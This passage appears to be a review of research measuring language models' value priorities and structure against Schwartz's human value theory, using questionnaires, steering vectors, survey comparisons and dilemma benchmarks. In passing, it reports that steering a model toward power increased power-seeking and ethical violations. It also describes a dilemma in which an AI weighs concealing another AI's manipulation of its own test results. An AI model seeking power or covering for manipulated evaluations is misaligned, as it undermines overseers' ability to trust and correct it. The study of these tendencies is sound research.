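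The vectors affect what the model writes. When Han and colleagues added a value's unprompted vector to the model's activations, the model's rating of that value on the English questionnaire rose by an average of 1.86 points on the six-point scale. In a test based on text adventure games, adding the power vector led to more power-seeking and more ethical violations, while adding the benevolence vector reduced both. But the model has a vector for power whether or not it usually favours power. So the arrangement of the ten vectors, like the circle of correlations in people, is compatible with any order of priorities.

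*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026), the newest study, suggests that the arrangement depends heavily on how researchers find the vectors. It used about 26,000 examples covering Schwartz's 19 values and an added one, objectivity. It compared the similarity of every pair of vectors with the similarity expected if the values were evenly spaced around a circle. The table gives the rank correlations for the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, trained only to predict text, and the version further trained to follow instructions.

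| How the researchers found the vectors | Base model | Instruction-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| From differences in activations (four methods) | 0.27 to 0.51 | 0.20 to 0.33 |
| By searching for a vector that produces the desired answer (three methods) | 0.03 to 0.12 | -0.06 to 0.06 |

Vectors found by searching for the desired answer changed the model's choices about as well as the others, but their arrangement was almost unrelated to the circle. So researchers can make a model favour benevolence without using anything like the human structure. With the methods that matched the circle better, however, pushing the model towards one value also made it choose compatible values more often and opposing values less often. The side effects of the other methods were harder to predict.

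Even the best correlation, 0.51, leaves much of the arrangement unexplained. Abootorabi and colleagues report a tiny probability that the correlation arose by chance, but they calculated it as if the 190 pairs of values were independent, although each value appears in 19 of them. The difference between methods is more persuasive, because it also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and when they reworded all the examples.

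All the methods gave a weaker match to the human structure in the instruction-trained model than in the base model. The base model learned from human writing but had no training as an assistant, so its clearer circle probably comes from how people write about values. In this model at least, the training that gives a chatbot its usual manner and preferences seems to weaken the human pattern.

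## Scoring a model against the human ranking

Testing a model's priorities is simpler than testing its structure because one profile is enough. Rozen and colleagues followed the usual steps of averaging each model's PVQ-RR ratings for each of the 19 values and centring the results. They then ranked the values and calculated the rank correlation with the average ranking in Schwartz and Cieciuch's 49 cultural groups.

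The alternative is to measure the distance between the model's profile and the human one:

distance = √[ Σ(m − h)² ]

Here m is the model's score for a value, h is the human average, and Σ is the sum over all the values. The two measures can disagree, as in this invented example with four values.

| | Benevolence | Self-direction | Tradition | Power | Rank correlation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
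| Human average | 1.0 | 0.5 | -0.5 | -1.0 | | |
| Model A | 2.0 | 1.0 | -1.0 | -2.0 | 1.00 | 1.58 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 1.0 | -0.5 | -1.0 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

Model A ranks the values in the human order, but each of its scores is twice as far from zero as the human score. Model B swaps the top two values, yet it is less than half as far from the human profile as Model A. Rank correlation is suited to checking whether a model puts the same values first. Distance also reflects how strongly the model favours them, but it means little unless we know how far human groups are from each other.

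### The first studies

The earliest work, *What does ChatGPT return about human values?* (Fischer, Luczak-Roesch and Karl, 2023), used neither measure and counted words in the model's replies instead of asking for ratings. The researchers prompted gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, to elaborate on each PVQ-RR item five times. In the 285 replies, they counted words from a dictionary of 1,068 terms that psychologists associate with the ten values. Words for universalism were the most common (1,385), followed by self-direction (1,285) and benevolence (1,095). Across the ten values, the counts correlated at 0.56 with average human ratings from nine countries. When the prompts contained only the names of values, the correlation was 0.12. Fischer and colleagues concluded that the model showed little explicit bias towards particular values.

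These counts are weak evidence about priorities. The PVQ-RR has nine items on universalism and only three each on tradition, hedonism and stimulation, which had the three lowest counts. The choice of prompts could therefore have produced much of the order. The dictionary is also uneven, with 140 words for self-direction and 85 for security.

In *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values* (2024), Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues gave the questionnaire itself to Bard, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ten times each in August 2023. The prompt asked how well each statement matched the personality the chatbot's creators wanted it to have, so the answers may describe the creators' supposed intentions more than the chatbot's own tendencies. For each of the 19 values, the researchers compared each chatbot's average score with that of the median human group.

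All four chatbots rated universalism higher than people do, and achievement, face and power lower. Three also rated self-direction higher. The four differed from one another on benevolence and conformity. Some of these differences from the human ratings would not show up in a rank correlation. People already put power last, for instance, so rating it even lower doesn't change the order.

Hadar-Shoval and colleagues judged each difference between a chatbot and the median human group against the variation across the chatbot's ten runs. A chatbot that gives nearly the same answers every time can therefore differ significantly from the median group and still be well within the range of the 49 groups. The researchers also gave the chatbots two dilemmas from mental health care, one pitting universalism against power and the other self-direction against tradition. Every chatbot chose universalism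 and self-direction all ten times. The researchers take this as evidence that the profiles predict decisions. But most human groups also rank universalism above power and self-direction above tradition, so the choices fit the usual human order as well as they fit the chatbots' departures from it.

Rozen and colleagues found rank correlations with the human ranking above 0.8 for many combinations of model and prompt. The clearest exception was GPT-4, which produced a ranking that barely agreed with the human one when given the plain prompt. They conclude that models can reproduce the average ranking of human populations.

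That conclusion applies to populations of characters. When each prompt named a value, the named values covered the whole circle, so their effects should largely cancel out in the average. The average should then mostly reflect how the model tends to rate the values whichever character it is playing, and it came close to the human order. The models have evidently learned what most people care about, but GPT-4's result with the plain prompt is a reason to doubt that they have the same priorities when nobody assigns them a character.

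The ranking was also easier to reproduce than the circle. When Gemini Pro answered under assigned names at temperature 0, the rank correlation between its averages and the human ones, calculated from the published ranks, was 0.84. It passed this test of priorities but largely failed the test of structure in the same condition, because its map of correlations was far from the human one.

### The same order at different distances

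The averages that Rozen and colleagues published can also be used to calculate distances. The table compares two cases at temperature 0, showing six of the 19 values and the results for all 19.

| | Human average | Llama 3.1 70B, named values | Gemini Pro, assigned names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence: caring | 0.79 | 0.80 | 1.56 |
| Self-direction: thought | 0.58 | 0.48 | 1.48 |
| Universalism: tolerance | 0.37 | 0.90 | 1.63 |
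| Security: personal | 0.28 | 0.23 | -0.75 |
| Tradition | -0.72 | -0.68 | -0.88 |
| Power: dominance | -1.40 | -1.86 | -2.98 |
| Rank correlation | | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Distance | | 1.4 | 4.1 |

Gemini Pro has a marginally better rank correlation with the human order than Llama, but it is three times as far from the human profile. The spread of Schwartz and Cieciuch's 49 groups implies that a typical group is about 1.2 from the average, if the groups' scores for each value are roughly normally distributed. By this measure, Llama resembles a slightly unusual human group, but Gemini Pro does not.

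Much of the difference comes from exaggeration. Gemini Pro rates many of the values that people favour higher than people do, and the power values much lower. The other models also exaggerate at the bottom of the ranking. The published averages cover six models, two types of prompt and two temperatures. In all 24 combinations, the model put power through dominance last or second to last, as people do, but scored it between -1.64 and -2.98, below the human average of -1.40.

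A model's ranking can correlate strongly with the human one even when the model doesn't distinguish among the top values. When GPT-4 answered under assigned names at temperature 0, six values tied at 0.66: both kinds of benevolence, both kinds of self-direction, and the universalism values of concern and tolerance. These are also the top six for people, so the rank correlation is high, at about 0.90. But because the six tied, GPT-4's answers give no reason to say that it puts benevolence first.

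### Values in story morals

Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, looked for values in the morals that people and chatbots draw from stories, a task closer to ordinary chatbot use than rating portraits of imaginary people. They took summaries of 14 novels, each from a country with a different main language, and translated every summary into all 14 languages. For each story in each language, three people each wrote a moral, for a total of 588. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 196 each, playing a native speaker from the relevant country.

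The same two models then labelled each moral with whichever of the ten values they found in it. The table gives the percentage of morals to which GPT-4o assigned each value.

| Value | People's morals | Gemini's morals | GPT-4o's morals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 17.3 | 24.0 | 44.9 |
| Self-direction | 16.2 | 33.2 | 42.9 |
| Universalism | 13.9 | 17.3 | 29.1 |
| Benevolence | 12.9 | 26.5 | 33.2 |
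| Conformity | 6.8 | 8.2 | 8.7 |
| Stimulation | 5.3 | 3.6 | 9.7 |
| Achievement | 3.6 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Hedonism | 3.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Power | 2.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Tradition | 1.2 | 3.1 | 1.0 |

Security, self-direction, universalism and benevolence are the four most common values in every column, and power is at or near the bottom. The rank correlation with the order in Schwartz and Bardi's 13 national samples is 0.84 for people's morals, 0.77 for GPT-4o's and 0.89 for Gemini's, so by this measure the models are about as typical as the people.

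GPT-4o found none of the ten values in 35.9% of people's morals, but in only 2.6% of the models'. When Gemini did the labelling, the figures were 4.8% and 0.1%. The size of the gap depends heavily on the labeller, but both labellers found values more often in the models' morals. Wu and Piper suggest that models state widely shared values more explicitly than people do. One person's moral was "Fate always finds you", which fits none of Schwartz's values very well. Models more often wrote about justice, truth and sacrifice.

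Both labellers also found power and hedonism less often in the models' morals than in people's. This resembles the exaggeration in the questionnaire results, where models rated the least popular values even lower than people did. Wu and Piper say achievement was also less common in the models' morals, but Gemini's labels show it was more common, appearing in 17.3% of each model's morals and 14.3% of people's.

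A label shows that a moral involves a value, but not whether the moral supports or opposes it. For example, both labellers assigned power to a warning that the quest for power can destroy a civilization. To keep out answers written with AI, Wu and Piper also replaced about 12% of the human morals for being too similar to the models' morals. This may have left the human morals slightly less like the models' than they should be, which could have widened the gap between them.

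### 106 models and the World Values Survey

The largest comparison of profiles measures the distance between them. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported on 23 closed and 83 open models that had answered 242 World Values Survey questions about religion, politics, economics and society. They asked each question with each of 625 invented backgrounds, about 150,000 queries per model. The backgrounds combined five levels each of economic pressure, social norms, risk in the community and position in a hierarchy. They converted the answers from the models and about 95,000 human respondents into scores from 0 to 1 on each of the ten values.

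The average distance between people was 0.527. Zhang and colleagues give results for 22 models, and only two, both small versions of the Chinese open model Hunyuan, were closer than that to the human average. They report an average distance of 0.984 for closed models and 0.752 for open ones. The table shows some of the models and the values each scored highest on.

| Model | Distance from the human average | Top three values |
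|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan 7B | 0.410 | Hedonism, power, benevolence |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.608 | Achievement, stimulation, conformity |
| GPT-4o | 0.952 | Stimulation, universalism, achievement |
| GPT-5 | 0.974 | Stimulation, hedonism, universalism |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.505 | Universalism, hedonism, benevolence |

Two groups can have the same average and still differ in how much their members vary. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared whole distributions. They treated the profiles of each model, and of the people in each country, as a cloud of points in the ten-value space, and measured the distance W between two clouds:

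W² = ‖μₘ − μₕ‖² + T

The first term is the squared distance between the centres of the model's cloud and the human cloud. The second, T, depends on how the clouds differ in size and shape, and is zero when these match. About 92% of W² came from the first term, so the models differ from people mainly in their average scores. The largest distance between any two countries was 0.484, and most models were further than that from even their closest country.

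The models' answers also varied less than people's. Of 21 representative models, 11 varied less than the least varied national group. Zhang and colleagues call the overall pattern value crystallization. In their view, training condenses the variety of human values into a narrow, idealised profile that no human population has. Wu and Piper similarly found that the morals most models drew from the same story were more alike across languages than the morals people drew.

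The scoring reduces variation in the models, which weakens the evidence on spread. A person chooses one answer to each question, while a model's score is the average of all possible answers, weighted by the probability it gives each. If half of a population calls something very important (1) and half calls it not at all important (0), their scores vary as much as possible. A model that gives each of those answers a probability of one half scores 0.5 every time, so it shows no variation. The evidence is also weaker because the models' spread comes from changes to the background story rather than from differences between individuals.

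A model can match the human order and still fall outside the human range, either because it exaggerates the differences between values or because it gives higher scores throughout. Zhang and colleagues did not centre the scores, so a reader can't tell how much of the distance comes from each. For example, a model that scores 0.2 above the human average on all ten values has a rank correlation of 1 with the human order, but its distance is √(10 × 0.2²), or 0.63, which is more than the average distance between people. Centring both profiles would reduce that distance to zero.

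### A human baseline with power near the top

A more serious peculiarity is that the top three values in the study's human average are universalism, power and conformity, although power comes last in the shared ranking. Zhang and colleagues sort people into five groups, and the largest, with 37% of respondents, ranks power first. Unusual respondents probably don't explain this, since Fischer and Schwartz found broad agreement between countries on value priorities in an earlier wave of the World Values Survey, which Zhang and colleagues also used.

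The more likely cause is how Zhang and colleagues turned survey answers into values. Most of the survey's questions are about opinions and habits, and were not written to measure the values in Schwartz's theory. The researchers had five language models (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-R1) decide which values each question measures, and settled each label by majority vote.

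In an example from Zhang and colleagues, one question asks how important friends are in the respondent's life. The obvious label is benevolence, which concerns the people one is close to, but all five models labelled the question as stimulation and conformity. A respondent who calls friends very important therefore gets the maximum score of 1 towards both values. Zhang and colleagues treat the unanimous vote as a sign of high confidence. But agreement among five models gives little protection against mislabelling, because language models tend to make the same mistakes about values, as Chetvergov and colleagues found when models labelled short texts.

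Even with perfect labels, the order would not be meaningful. On Schwartz's questionnaires, people rate every value in the same way, but here each value's score is the average answer to a different set of questions, and people agree with some questions much more than others. If most people agree with the questions assigned to power, power gets a high score even if they care little about power. The human order therefore partly reflects which questions the survey contains.

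Power may also depend on very few questions. In a later experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to change the values of two small models. All the changes in power they report, such as 0.165, 0.495 and 0.835, are what one would get by averaging the answers to two questions with four possible answers each. The changes in security take many more values, as expected from a longer list of questions. If this inference is right, a single answer can change a respondent's power score a lot, which would also make power unusually influential in sorting people into groups.

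These problems undermine one of the study's more alarming conclusions. Of the five human groups, most of the closed models in the results table are closest to a 10.5% minority with high scores on stimulation, power and self-direction. Zhang and colleagues infer that the models' values correspond to those of people with an extreme orientation towards power. But only one of the 22 listed models, Hunyuan 7B, has power among its top three values. The others could be close to this group because of stimulation, which most of the closed models score highest on, and a model can earn points for stimulation by saying that friends matter.

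Results from Schwartz's own items make the labels look even less reliable. GPT-4 ranked stimulation 15th or 16th of 19 values in the results Rozen and colleagues published, while its successors GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 rank it first of ten here. Differences between the models and prompts could explain some of this change, but the labels are a simpler explanation for most of it.

The labels did not create the gap between models and people. Zhang and colleagues scored both the same way, so a model that gave the same average answer as people to every question would have had the same average profile, however badly the questions were labelled. The models must therefore have answered many questions differently. But the labels do affect the size of the gap, because a question assigned to two values counts twice, and a question counts for more when few others are assigned to its value. The invented backgrounds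 may also account for some of the gap. The human respondents did not have to imagine that they were poor or in danger before answering, and Zhang and colleagues found that such pressures changed the models' scores considerably.

The study is good evidence that models' average answers to the World Values Survey differ from people's, but much weaker evidence about which values the models rank highest. The PVQ-RR results are more informative about that ranking, even though they come from older models, because the items measure the values directly and people rank power at the bottom.

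## Whether a model has one ranking to score

Scoring a model by its rank correlation with the human order of values assumes that the model has a single ranking that stays the same however researchers ask about it. If a model puts benevolence first on a questionnaire but security first when it gives advice, it has at least two rankings, and its score depends on which one the researchers measured.

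Chetvergov and colleagues tested the assumption in August 2026 with STONIC, a benchmark that presents each situation to a model in several ways. They ran it on 35 configurations of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Twenty were trained to follow instructions, and 15 were base models. The 5,144 situations come from four existing sets: personal problems, everyday dilemmas, short moral choices and conflicts that an AI system might face at work. Each has two or five prepared answers.

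### Four ways of asking

| Way of asking | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Rates the 40 portraits of the original PVQ |
| Rating | Reads one prepared answer at a time and rates how well it matches its own thoughts |
| Choice | Picks between two prepared answers, once in each order |
| Free answer | Writes a short answer without seeing the prepared ones |

The simplest test needs no value labels. A model scores 1 when it chooses the answer it had rated higher, 0 when it chooses the other, and 0.5 when it had rated them equally. Random choices would average 0.5. Of the 17 configurations with usable data, ten met every requirement for a result that holds across the four sets. Their median score was 0.73, and the highest was 0.86, for Qwen3.6 27B. The other seven also scored above 0.5 in every set, but seem to have given too many answers the program could not read. Most of the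 18 configurations without usable data were base models that did not follow the required format.

So a model's ratings help predict its later choices. That doesn't yet show that the model has a stable order of values, since it could rate an answer highly and later choose it simply because that answer is more sensible.

Choices also depended on the order of the options. All 18 configurations with enough data significantly favoured one position, ten the first and eight the second. Ministral 8B picked the first answer about 66% of the time. Chetvergov and colleagues therefore presented every pair in both orders. In a study that used only one order, part of this bias could look like a preference between values.

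The value profiles come from ValueLlama, a language model trained to judge whether a text supports or opposes a value. A value scores higher when the model being tested rates answers that support it above the alternatives, or chooses them instead. When the model answers freely, ValueLlama scores the model's own text. The table shows how well the resulting rankings agree within each configuration.

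| Orders compared | Configurations | Median rank correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating and choice | 17 | 0.73 | -0.38 to 0.95 |
| Rating and free answer | 18 | 0.43 | -0.48 to 0.66 |
| Choice and free answer | 23 | 0.50 | 0.13 to 0.70 |
| Questionnaire and free answer | 14 | 0.04 | -0.18 to 0.46 |

The figure of 0.73 is probably too high, because the ratings and choices concern the same prepared answers with the same labels. A mislabelled answer therefore pushes both profiles in the same direction. The lower figures are uncertain because ValueLlama found no value in 47% of the free answers. No configuration had enough labelled text in all four sets to support the claim that its ratings and free answers share one profile. Chetvergov and colleagues rightly treat this as missing evidence, not as proof that the profiles differ.

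An average can hide differences between a model's ratings, choices and free answers, as one case about a divorce shows. GLM-4.7-Flash rated an answer about personal growth and a support network highest, but when it had to choose between prepared answers, a different one won all eight of its comparisons. When it wrote its own answer, it recommended a divorce lawyer and a plan for regaining control.

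Models were more consistent when judging answers they had written. When Chetvergov and colleagues later paired each free answer with the prepared ones, all 17 configurations that met the requirements preferred their own answers. The median margin was 0.79, where 1 would mean that the model's own answer won every comparison in both orders. This is strong evidence of continuity between what models write and what they choose, but they may have preferred a familiar style or a fuller answer, regardless of the values it expressed.

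### Four rankings against the human one

Chetvergov and colleagues also published the average order of the ten values for each way of asking. The table compares these orders with the shared ranking from Schwartz and Bardi's 13 national samples. The rank correlations in the last row were calculated for this report.

| Value | Shared ranking | Questionnaire | Rating | Choice | Free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
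| Benevolence | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Self-direction | 2.5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Universalism | 2.5 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Security | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Conformity | 5 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Achievement | 6 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Hedonism | 7 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Stimulation | 8 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Tradition | 9 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Power | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Configurations | | 14 | 18 | 23 | 34 |
| Rank correlation with shared ranking | | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

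In the questionnaire column, conformity is four places from its human rank and hedonism is three. These gaps contribute 16 and 9 to a total squared difference of 38.5, which gives a correlation of 0.77, not far below the 0.82 of a typical student sample. A researcher who used only the questionnaire would conclude that these models' value priorities are fairly human. The ratings alone would be much weaker evidence for that conclusion, since about one in twenty random orders of ten values would correlate with the human ranking at 0.56 or more.

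The number of configurations differs between columns, so some of the variation comes from averaging over different models. Base models, for instance, supply many of the free answers but few of the ratings. But the orders still differ from one another more than you would expect from their scores. The questionnaire and rating orders both correlate positively with the human ranking, but their correlation with each other is only 0.10.

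Conformity moves furthest, from ninth on the questionnaire to first in ratings. Universalism falls from second on the questionnaire to ninth in free answers. ValueLlama detected universalism in only 4.5% of those answers, but nearly all the answers where it appeared supported it. Self-direction appeared in 28% of the answers, but support for it was much more mixed. An average over all answers combines how often a value comes up with how strongly the model supports it, so a value can rank low because the situations seldom raise it. The leading value also varied with the type of situation. It was security in the AI conflicts and the short moral choices, conformity in the everyday dilemmas, and benevolence in the personal problems.

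A model's ranking depends just as much on the scoring tool. Chetvergov and colleagues extracted the value-related statements from each free answer and scored them with two tools. Universalism came second to last with ValueLlama and first with a classifier based on DeBERTa, an older type of language model. Some disagreement is expected, because the classifier detects whether a text mentions a value, while ValueLlama also judges whether the text supports it. But in a small check of eight answers where ValueLlama found nothing and the classifier found a strong value, all eight contained an explicit statement of value.

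Three people also labelled 200 of the free answers. Each tool was tested on how well its scores separated the values that most annotators found in an answer from the other values, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ValueLlama reached 0.585, the DeBERTa classifier 0.784 and a third tool, FULCRA, 0.893 on the 91 answers for which it had scores. The last three columns of the table above come from ValueLlama's scores, although it wasn't designed for this task, so the free-answer ranking is the least secure of the four. Better software would not remove all the uncertainty, because the annotators agreed only moderately with one another.

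The models that labelled short Russian texts for Chetvergov and colleagues would also tend to score universalism too low in a profile, because they chose it for only 5.8% of the texts when it was the correct label for 10%.

### Frontier models in concrete conflicts

STONIC covers fairly small models. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one that scored 106 models) tests ten larger ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Each model answered the 40-item PVQ and then 1,440 questions about situations where two opposed values conflict. GPT-4o rated how strongly each response expressed a value, and its scores agreed with those of three human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

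The profiles changed in much the same way across models. Compared with the questionnaire, tradition and benevolence became relatively more important in all ten models, by an average of 0.78 and 0.64 points on the six-point scale. Conformity fell by 0.99 points on average and universalism by 0.53.

Two of these changes match STONIC, where tradition also ranked higher, and universalism lower, in concrete situations than on the questionnaire. Conformity moved in opposite directions in the two studies, probably because Zhang and colleagues compared conformity only with self-direction, stimulation and hedonism, while the prepared answers in STONIC could differ on any values. Knowing that a test uses concrete situations is therefore not enough to predict the ranking it will produce.

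The design also doesn't test much of the ranking through direct choices. It uses 12 pairs of values from opposite sides of Schwartz's circle, so no pair sets benevolence against self-direction or security. Benevolence's rank relative to either one depends on scores from separate conflicts.

Zhang and colleagues publish complete rankings from these conflicts for two models, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max. By this report's calculation, both have a rank correlation of 0.78 with the shared human ranking. So newer models can come fairly close to the human order outside a questionnaire, at least under a neutral prompt. When the prompt told the models to act as someone governed by a single supreme value, that value ranked first in all 20 tests, including those for power and hedonism.

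That instruction asks for role-play. Pressure is a fairer test of a model's own priorities because it doesn't assign the model a value to hold. Zhang and colleagues told the models that delay would cause systemic failure and that they had to sacrifice one value for the other. Security then became relatively more important and hedonism less important in all ten models. Tradition lost much of what it had gained.

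Even when a prompt invited criticism of a value, the models on average defended universalism and self-direction clearly, and benevolence and security slightly. They criticised the other six. The four defended values are also the top four in the shared human ranking. The models may therefore have a fairly stable division between values they endorse and values they readily criticise, even if the order within each group changes.

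### Stated values and chosen actions

The value-action gap is psychologists' term for a mismatch between what people say they value and what they do. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) tested seven models for this gap, using 56 values from Schwartz's older survey in 132 scenarios. Each scenario combined one of 12 countries with a topic such as health or religion. The model first stated whether it agreed with a value in that setting. In a separate task, it chose between two actions, one expressing the value and one going against it.

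The two answers conflicted in 14% to 19% of the 7,392 cases, depending on the model. Shen and colleagues emphasise F1 scores, which averaged 0.18 for the worst model and 0.56 for the best. But F1 here measures how well the rarer "disagree" answers match, so a model can score low even if its two answers match in more than 80% of cases. The overall match rate, in turn, overstates consistency because some answers match by chance. If a model answered "agree" three times out of four in each task, independently, its answers would still match 62.5% of the time.

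In nearly all of its mismatches, GPT-3.5-turbo rejected a value and then chose the action that expressed it, while Claude Sonnet 4 mostly did the reverse. GPT-4o-mini's large gaps between stated values and chosen actions included "independent" and "choosing own goals". Both belong to self-direction, which is near the top of the human ranking, so errors there could affect a score.

Some mismatches depend on how one reads the action. In a scenario about work in India, a model rejected social power but chose to make decisions for its team, delegate tasks and enforce deadlines. Shen and colleagues count this as endorsing power, though it could equally be ordinary management.

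In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) derived whole rankings of values from models' choices. They wrote 3,000 dilemmas for AI systems, which STONIC later used as one of its four sets. In one, an AI discovers that another AI has manipulated its test results, but reporting this would halt trials that are helping terminally ill patients. A decision to report counts as a win for truthfulness over the values behind the other action. They combined the wins using Elo, the chess rating system, in which beating a highly rated opponent earns more points.

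They compared this order with the one the models gave when asked directly which of two values mattered more. The rank correlation was -0.12 for GPT-4o and -0.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With only 16 values, neither figure is reliably different from zero, so the two orders look unrelated rather than reversed. The contrast is clearest for privacy, which both models ranked 14th when asked and first in their choices.

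These 16 values come from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI, and include professionalism and creativity, so the rankings can't be scored against Schwartz's, but they help show whether a model has a single order. Choices were fairly consistent across subject areas, and giving a model more time to reason changed its priorities little. But the order depended on whom an action affected. Averaged over ten models, justice ranked 6.9 places higher when the action affected people than when it affected other AI systems.

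One possible reason for unsettled priorities is that training seldom requires models to rank values. Liu, Ghate and colleagues (2026) note in *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* that value conflicts are scarce in the datasets used to align models. Their system, ConflictScope, automatically generates such conflicts for any list of values a researcher supplies.

### Whether people are more consistent

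People don't always act on their questionnaire answers either. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) had ten models and 47 Americans complete the 40-item PVQ and then choose among four actions, each representing a different value, in situations taken from Reddit posts. Across the ten values, the correlation between questionnaire scores and how often respondents chose each value's action was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people.

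On this evidence, models are hardly less consistent than people, but their choices may be weak evidence of their values. The choices of the ten models correlated at 0.99 or higher between every pair. The average human choices also correlated with theirs at 0.99, though individual people differed widely. The most likely explanation is that some values produced better advice. In one example, a mother objects to her former partner's plan to introduce their son to his new girlfriend. The options include insisting on her rights as a parent, appealing to family traditions and proposing a meeting to clarify what they had agreed. Someone who strongly values tradition might still suggest the meeting.

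The human answers were also noisy. When a situation appeared twice with its options in a different order, people gave the same answer only 69% of the time, which limits how well their choices could match any questionnaire.

Schwartz and Bardi cite studies that compare people and find that those who rate a value higher also act on it more, for example when they vote. Huang and colleagues ask a different question, whether the values a group rates highest are the ones it chooses most often. The answer can be no even when the studies' finding is true. Suppose that everyone usually picks the practical option, but people who rate tradition highest pick the traditional option 15% of the time and others pick it 5% of the time. The questionnaire then predicts a real difference in behaviour, even though the people who rate tradition highest seldom choose it.

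The equivalent test for models is whether those that rate security higher than others do also choose it more often. The ten models in Huang and colleagues' study made such similar choices that there were almost no differences for the ratings to predict. So although people also show a gap between their ratings and choices, that doesn't give a model's questionnaire scores the support that human scores have.

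According to research cited in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people's priorities also tend to change slowly over years, although brief interventions can shift what people report. A chatbot's developer or operator can change its instructions at any time, so a profile measured under one set of instructions may not describe the same model under another.

### What would justify a single profile

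Chetvergov and colleagues propose an order of work: establish that each way of asking is reliable and yields enough usable answers, test whether the results agree on the same situations, and only then consider combining them. The first step matters because unreliable measurements can't correlate strongly even if the same ranking lies behind both. Under the standard assumption that their errors are independent:

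observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

If ratings and free answers each had a reliability of 0.8, they would correlate at 0.8 if they measured the same ranking. The observed correlation of 0.43 would then imply a true correlation of about 0.54, which is too low for a single ranking. If each had a reliability of 0.45, the highest correlation to expect would be 0.45, and the low observed value would be due to measurement error.

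Agreement should also hold when researchers reword the prompt, reverse the options or use another scoring tool that agrees with human readers. The situations should set every value against a wide range of others, so that the ranking does not depend on a few comparisons. Because models tend to resemble one another, the differences between them should also carry over from ratings to choices, so that a model that rates tradition unusually high also chooses it unusually often.

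The most useful evidence would be that a ranking predicts what a model does in new situations. Chiu and colleagues report that the values behind models' choices in the study's dilemmas predict risky behaviour on HarmBench, a separate test of harmful requests. This supports using choice-based rankings to predict such behaviour, but not using a questionnaire ranking unrelated to them.

A narrower claim is easier to justify than a full ranking. Power came last in three of STONIC's four average orders and eighth in the other, so the claim that these models rank power low depends much less on how they are asked than the claim that they rank universalism second. Anyone scoring the rest of the order against the human ranking should report how the models were asked, the instructions and the scoring tool used.

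## Whether either yardstick gives a target

Even if a model gave the same ranking of values however researchers asked, its correlation with the human ranking would measure only how much the model resembles people. Researchers would still have to decide whether it should resemble people, which depends on what they are using the human reference for.

A researcher can use Schwartz's ten values as coordinates, describing a model's profile by its score on each. The researcher can also use the human average as a baseline to measure how far the profile is from what is typical. Or a developer can treat a particular profile as a target and any difference between it and the model's profile as a fault to correct.

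Schwartz and Bardi recommend the shared ranking as a "normative baseline", by which they mean a statistical norm, like those used in personality tests. In their example, a man scores 99 for neuroticism and 105 for conscientiousness. He seems more conscientious than neurotic, but the norm for neuroticism is lower than the norm for conscientiousness, and compared with those norms he is high in neuroticism and low in conscientiousness. The comparison doesn't imply that he ought to have an average amount of neuroticism.

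| Use | Structure | Priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | Which values are close and which conflict | Where each value comes in the order |
| Baseline | Whether a model's values correlate as people's do | Which values a model rates unusually high or low |
| Target | Coherence, in any direction | Benevolence first, power last |

The human reference is a target for a model meant to imitate people. A social scientist who wants a model to stand in for survey respondents needs it to reproduce human correlations and averages and to represent the minority who love power. Zhang and colleagues, who scored 106 models, conclude that current models are poor substitutes for people in such research because their profiles are too concentrated. An assistant that gives advice and writes software has a different job, which doesn't imply that it should have a typical person's values.

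### Coherence as a target

Schwartz's circle does not favour any direction, so a developer who adopted it as a target would require only coherence. The coherent power-seeker described earlier would meet that target. So coherence could be at most one requirement among several.

Matching the circle has some merit as a target, because people can predict a coherent agent from partial information. If a model that comes to rank power higher also ranks benevolence lower, a tester who notices either change has a warning of the other. The steering experiments of Abootorabi and colleagues are consistent with this, since the side effects of pushing a model towards one value were easier to predict with the methods that matched the circle better.

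But an assistant works for people with opposing values. It may help a family plan a traditional religious wedding, then help someone leave a steady job to sail round the world. To help them well, it has to give a lot of weight to tradition with the family and to stimulation with the sailor. Researchers who pooled the model's ratings over many such conversations would probably find the circle, because each user's values are roughly coherent and the model follows them. That circle would reflect the users' values, just as it reflects the characters' values in the persona experiments.

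A conversation with two people who disagree is a harder case. One partner may want to move abroad for the adventure while the other wants to keep a secure job near their parents. A good mediator gives real weight to both stimulation and security, which is an unusual profile under Schwartz's theory. A perfectly even-handed mediator would rate every value the same, so its centred scores would all be zero and there would be no structure to measure. Training a model for coherence could push it to take a side when it mediates.

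The circle also reflects human limits. Achievement conflicts with benevolence partly because people cannot spend the same hours on personal success and on helping others. A model that can hold thousands of conversations at once faces much less of that conflict, though other conflicts would remain, since no agent can both obey an instruction and refuse it. So a model could reasonably combine some values that people find hard to combine, and its low score for structure would then reflect its different circumstances.

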